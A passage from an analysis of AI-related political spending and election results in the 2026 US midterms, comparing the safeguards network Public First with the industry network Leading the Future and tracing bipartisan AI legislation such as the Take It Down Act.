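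Public First wants stronger safeguards. Carson leads its Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, formerly of the America First Policy Institute's AI team, leads its Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, their parent organisation, Public First Action, said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said $20 million of that came from Anthropic. As a nonprofit, Public First Action does not have to name its other donors.

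Public First's Republican committee initially raised more than its Democratic one, $5.1 million to $2.9 million in an early count by Citation Needed. But between April and June, the Democratic committee received about $13 million from the rest of the network and spent heavily on Alex Bores's campaign in New York. The Republican committee had about $315,000 left at the end of June, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

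Public First Action's $15 million conservative project followed in July, starting with more than $7 million of advertising for Republicans who support AI rules, including Hawley, Tom Cotton and Byron Donalds. Hawley does not face re-election until 2030, so the network must have wanted to reward or encourage him. Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, had already benefited from Leading the Future's money, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. A politician who gets help from both networks does not need to choose between them, so such spending may buy little more than access.

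Molly White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found that AI committees had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. But the Democratic figure appears to include the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Democrats ran against each other. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in that primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Without those two sums, the Democratic figure would be about $27 million, slightly less than the Republican one.

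Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them.

### Results by party

CNBC counted 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed in primaries, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. But the network mostly chose favourites. If each of the 26 candidates with a result had a 95% chance of winning without its help, the expected number of wins would still be about 25. White found that none of the major AI and cryptocurrency networks had backed an underdog.

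The general election was much harder. The table shows the main results from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), excluding Leading the Future's many safe seats.

| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | – |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) |
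| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | – |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | – | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |

In a Democratic wave this large, many Republicans would have lost whatever they thought about AI, so these losses don't show that Republicans gain nothing by supporting AI safeguards. The two networks wanted opposite policies, and each network's Republicans did badly. Only one of the eight Republicans in the table won, and if AI policy had nothing to do with which one, there was still a five in eight chance that it would be one of Public First's. In Florida's 25th District, the industry's candidate won and Public First's lost because the industry had picked the Democrat.

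The timing of the spending is another reason for caution. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First spent $960,000 on Marques and $263,000 on Ricketts in their primaries. Both won. A primary is a better test than a general election of whether Republican voters will accept a candidate with this kind of backing, because the national swing to the Democrats cannot affect it. But Ricketts was a sitting senator, and one contested primary in Alabama is very little evidence.

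The Democrats' victories are also hard to interpret. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, whom Rutinel unseated, but many other Democrats won Republican seats without its help. Wiener was running in San Francisco, which is heavily Democratic. To isolate the effect of AI money, researchers would have to predict each result from the district's past votes and the national swing. They would then have to compare candidates who had a network's support with similar ones who did not, and eight Republicans are too few for that comparison.

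White also lists a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, that spent about $2 million on four Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. Gage counts this group on the industry's side, which is odd if it is the Alliance that Brad Littlejohn helped found, since that one campaigns for safeguards.

Two other results are harder to attribute to the wave. Guardrails Alliance, a group funded by technology workers and unions, opposed five candidates who lost, including one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which carry no party label. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks the anger behind those votes also helped decide some of the main races. The local votes led to new rules more directly than anything the two networks paid for, although those rules cover land, water and electricity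 rather than dangerous models.

### From sponsors to a lasting law

Cruz and Klobuchar previously passed an AI law together, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. It had three advantages that a bill about catastrophic risk lacks: the victims were easy to identify, the first lady had campaigned for it, and it did not depend on overriding state laws.

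| Effort | Sponsors from both parties | Passed by a full chamber | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | No | No | No, and Trump cancelled it |
| AI Safety Institute bills, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes, both | Yes |
| Removal of the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Yes | Yes, the Senate | The final act left out the ban |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within the Senate's defence bill | Not in the final defence bill |
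| Trahan–Obernolte draft, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Senate talks, 2026 | No agreed bill | No | No |

In most of these cases, finding sponsors was easier than getting time for a vote or the president's agreement. A good reputation with members of both parties was not enough to secure either.

Democrats will control the timetable from January, which should help with the first. They will still be four votes short of beating a filibuster, but more than four Republican senators have already put their names to an AI bill, though not the same one. Overriding a veto would take many more. Most of the remaining Republicans hold seats the party could keep even in a terrible year, so they are more likely to lose to a primary challenger than to a Democrat. The opinion of conservative activists may therefore matter more to them than it did to the colleagues who lost.

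For now, California, New York and Illinois have the main laws on catastrophic AI risk. Democrats control all three state governments, which supports the case for passing strong rules wherever one party can. But the ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 would have blocked all three, and Senate Democrats could not have removed it without Republican votes.
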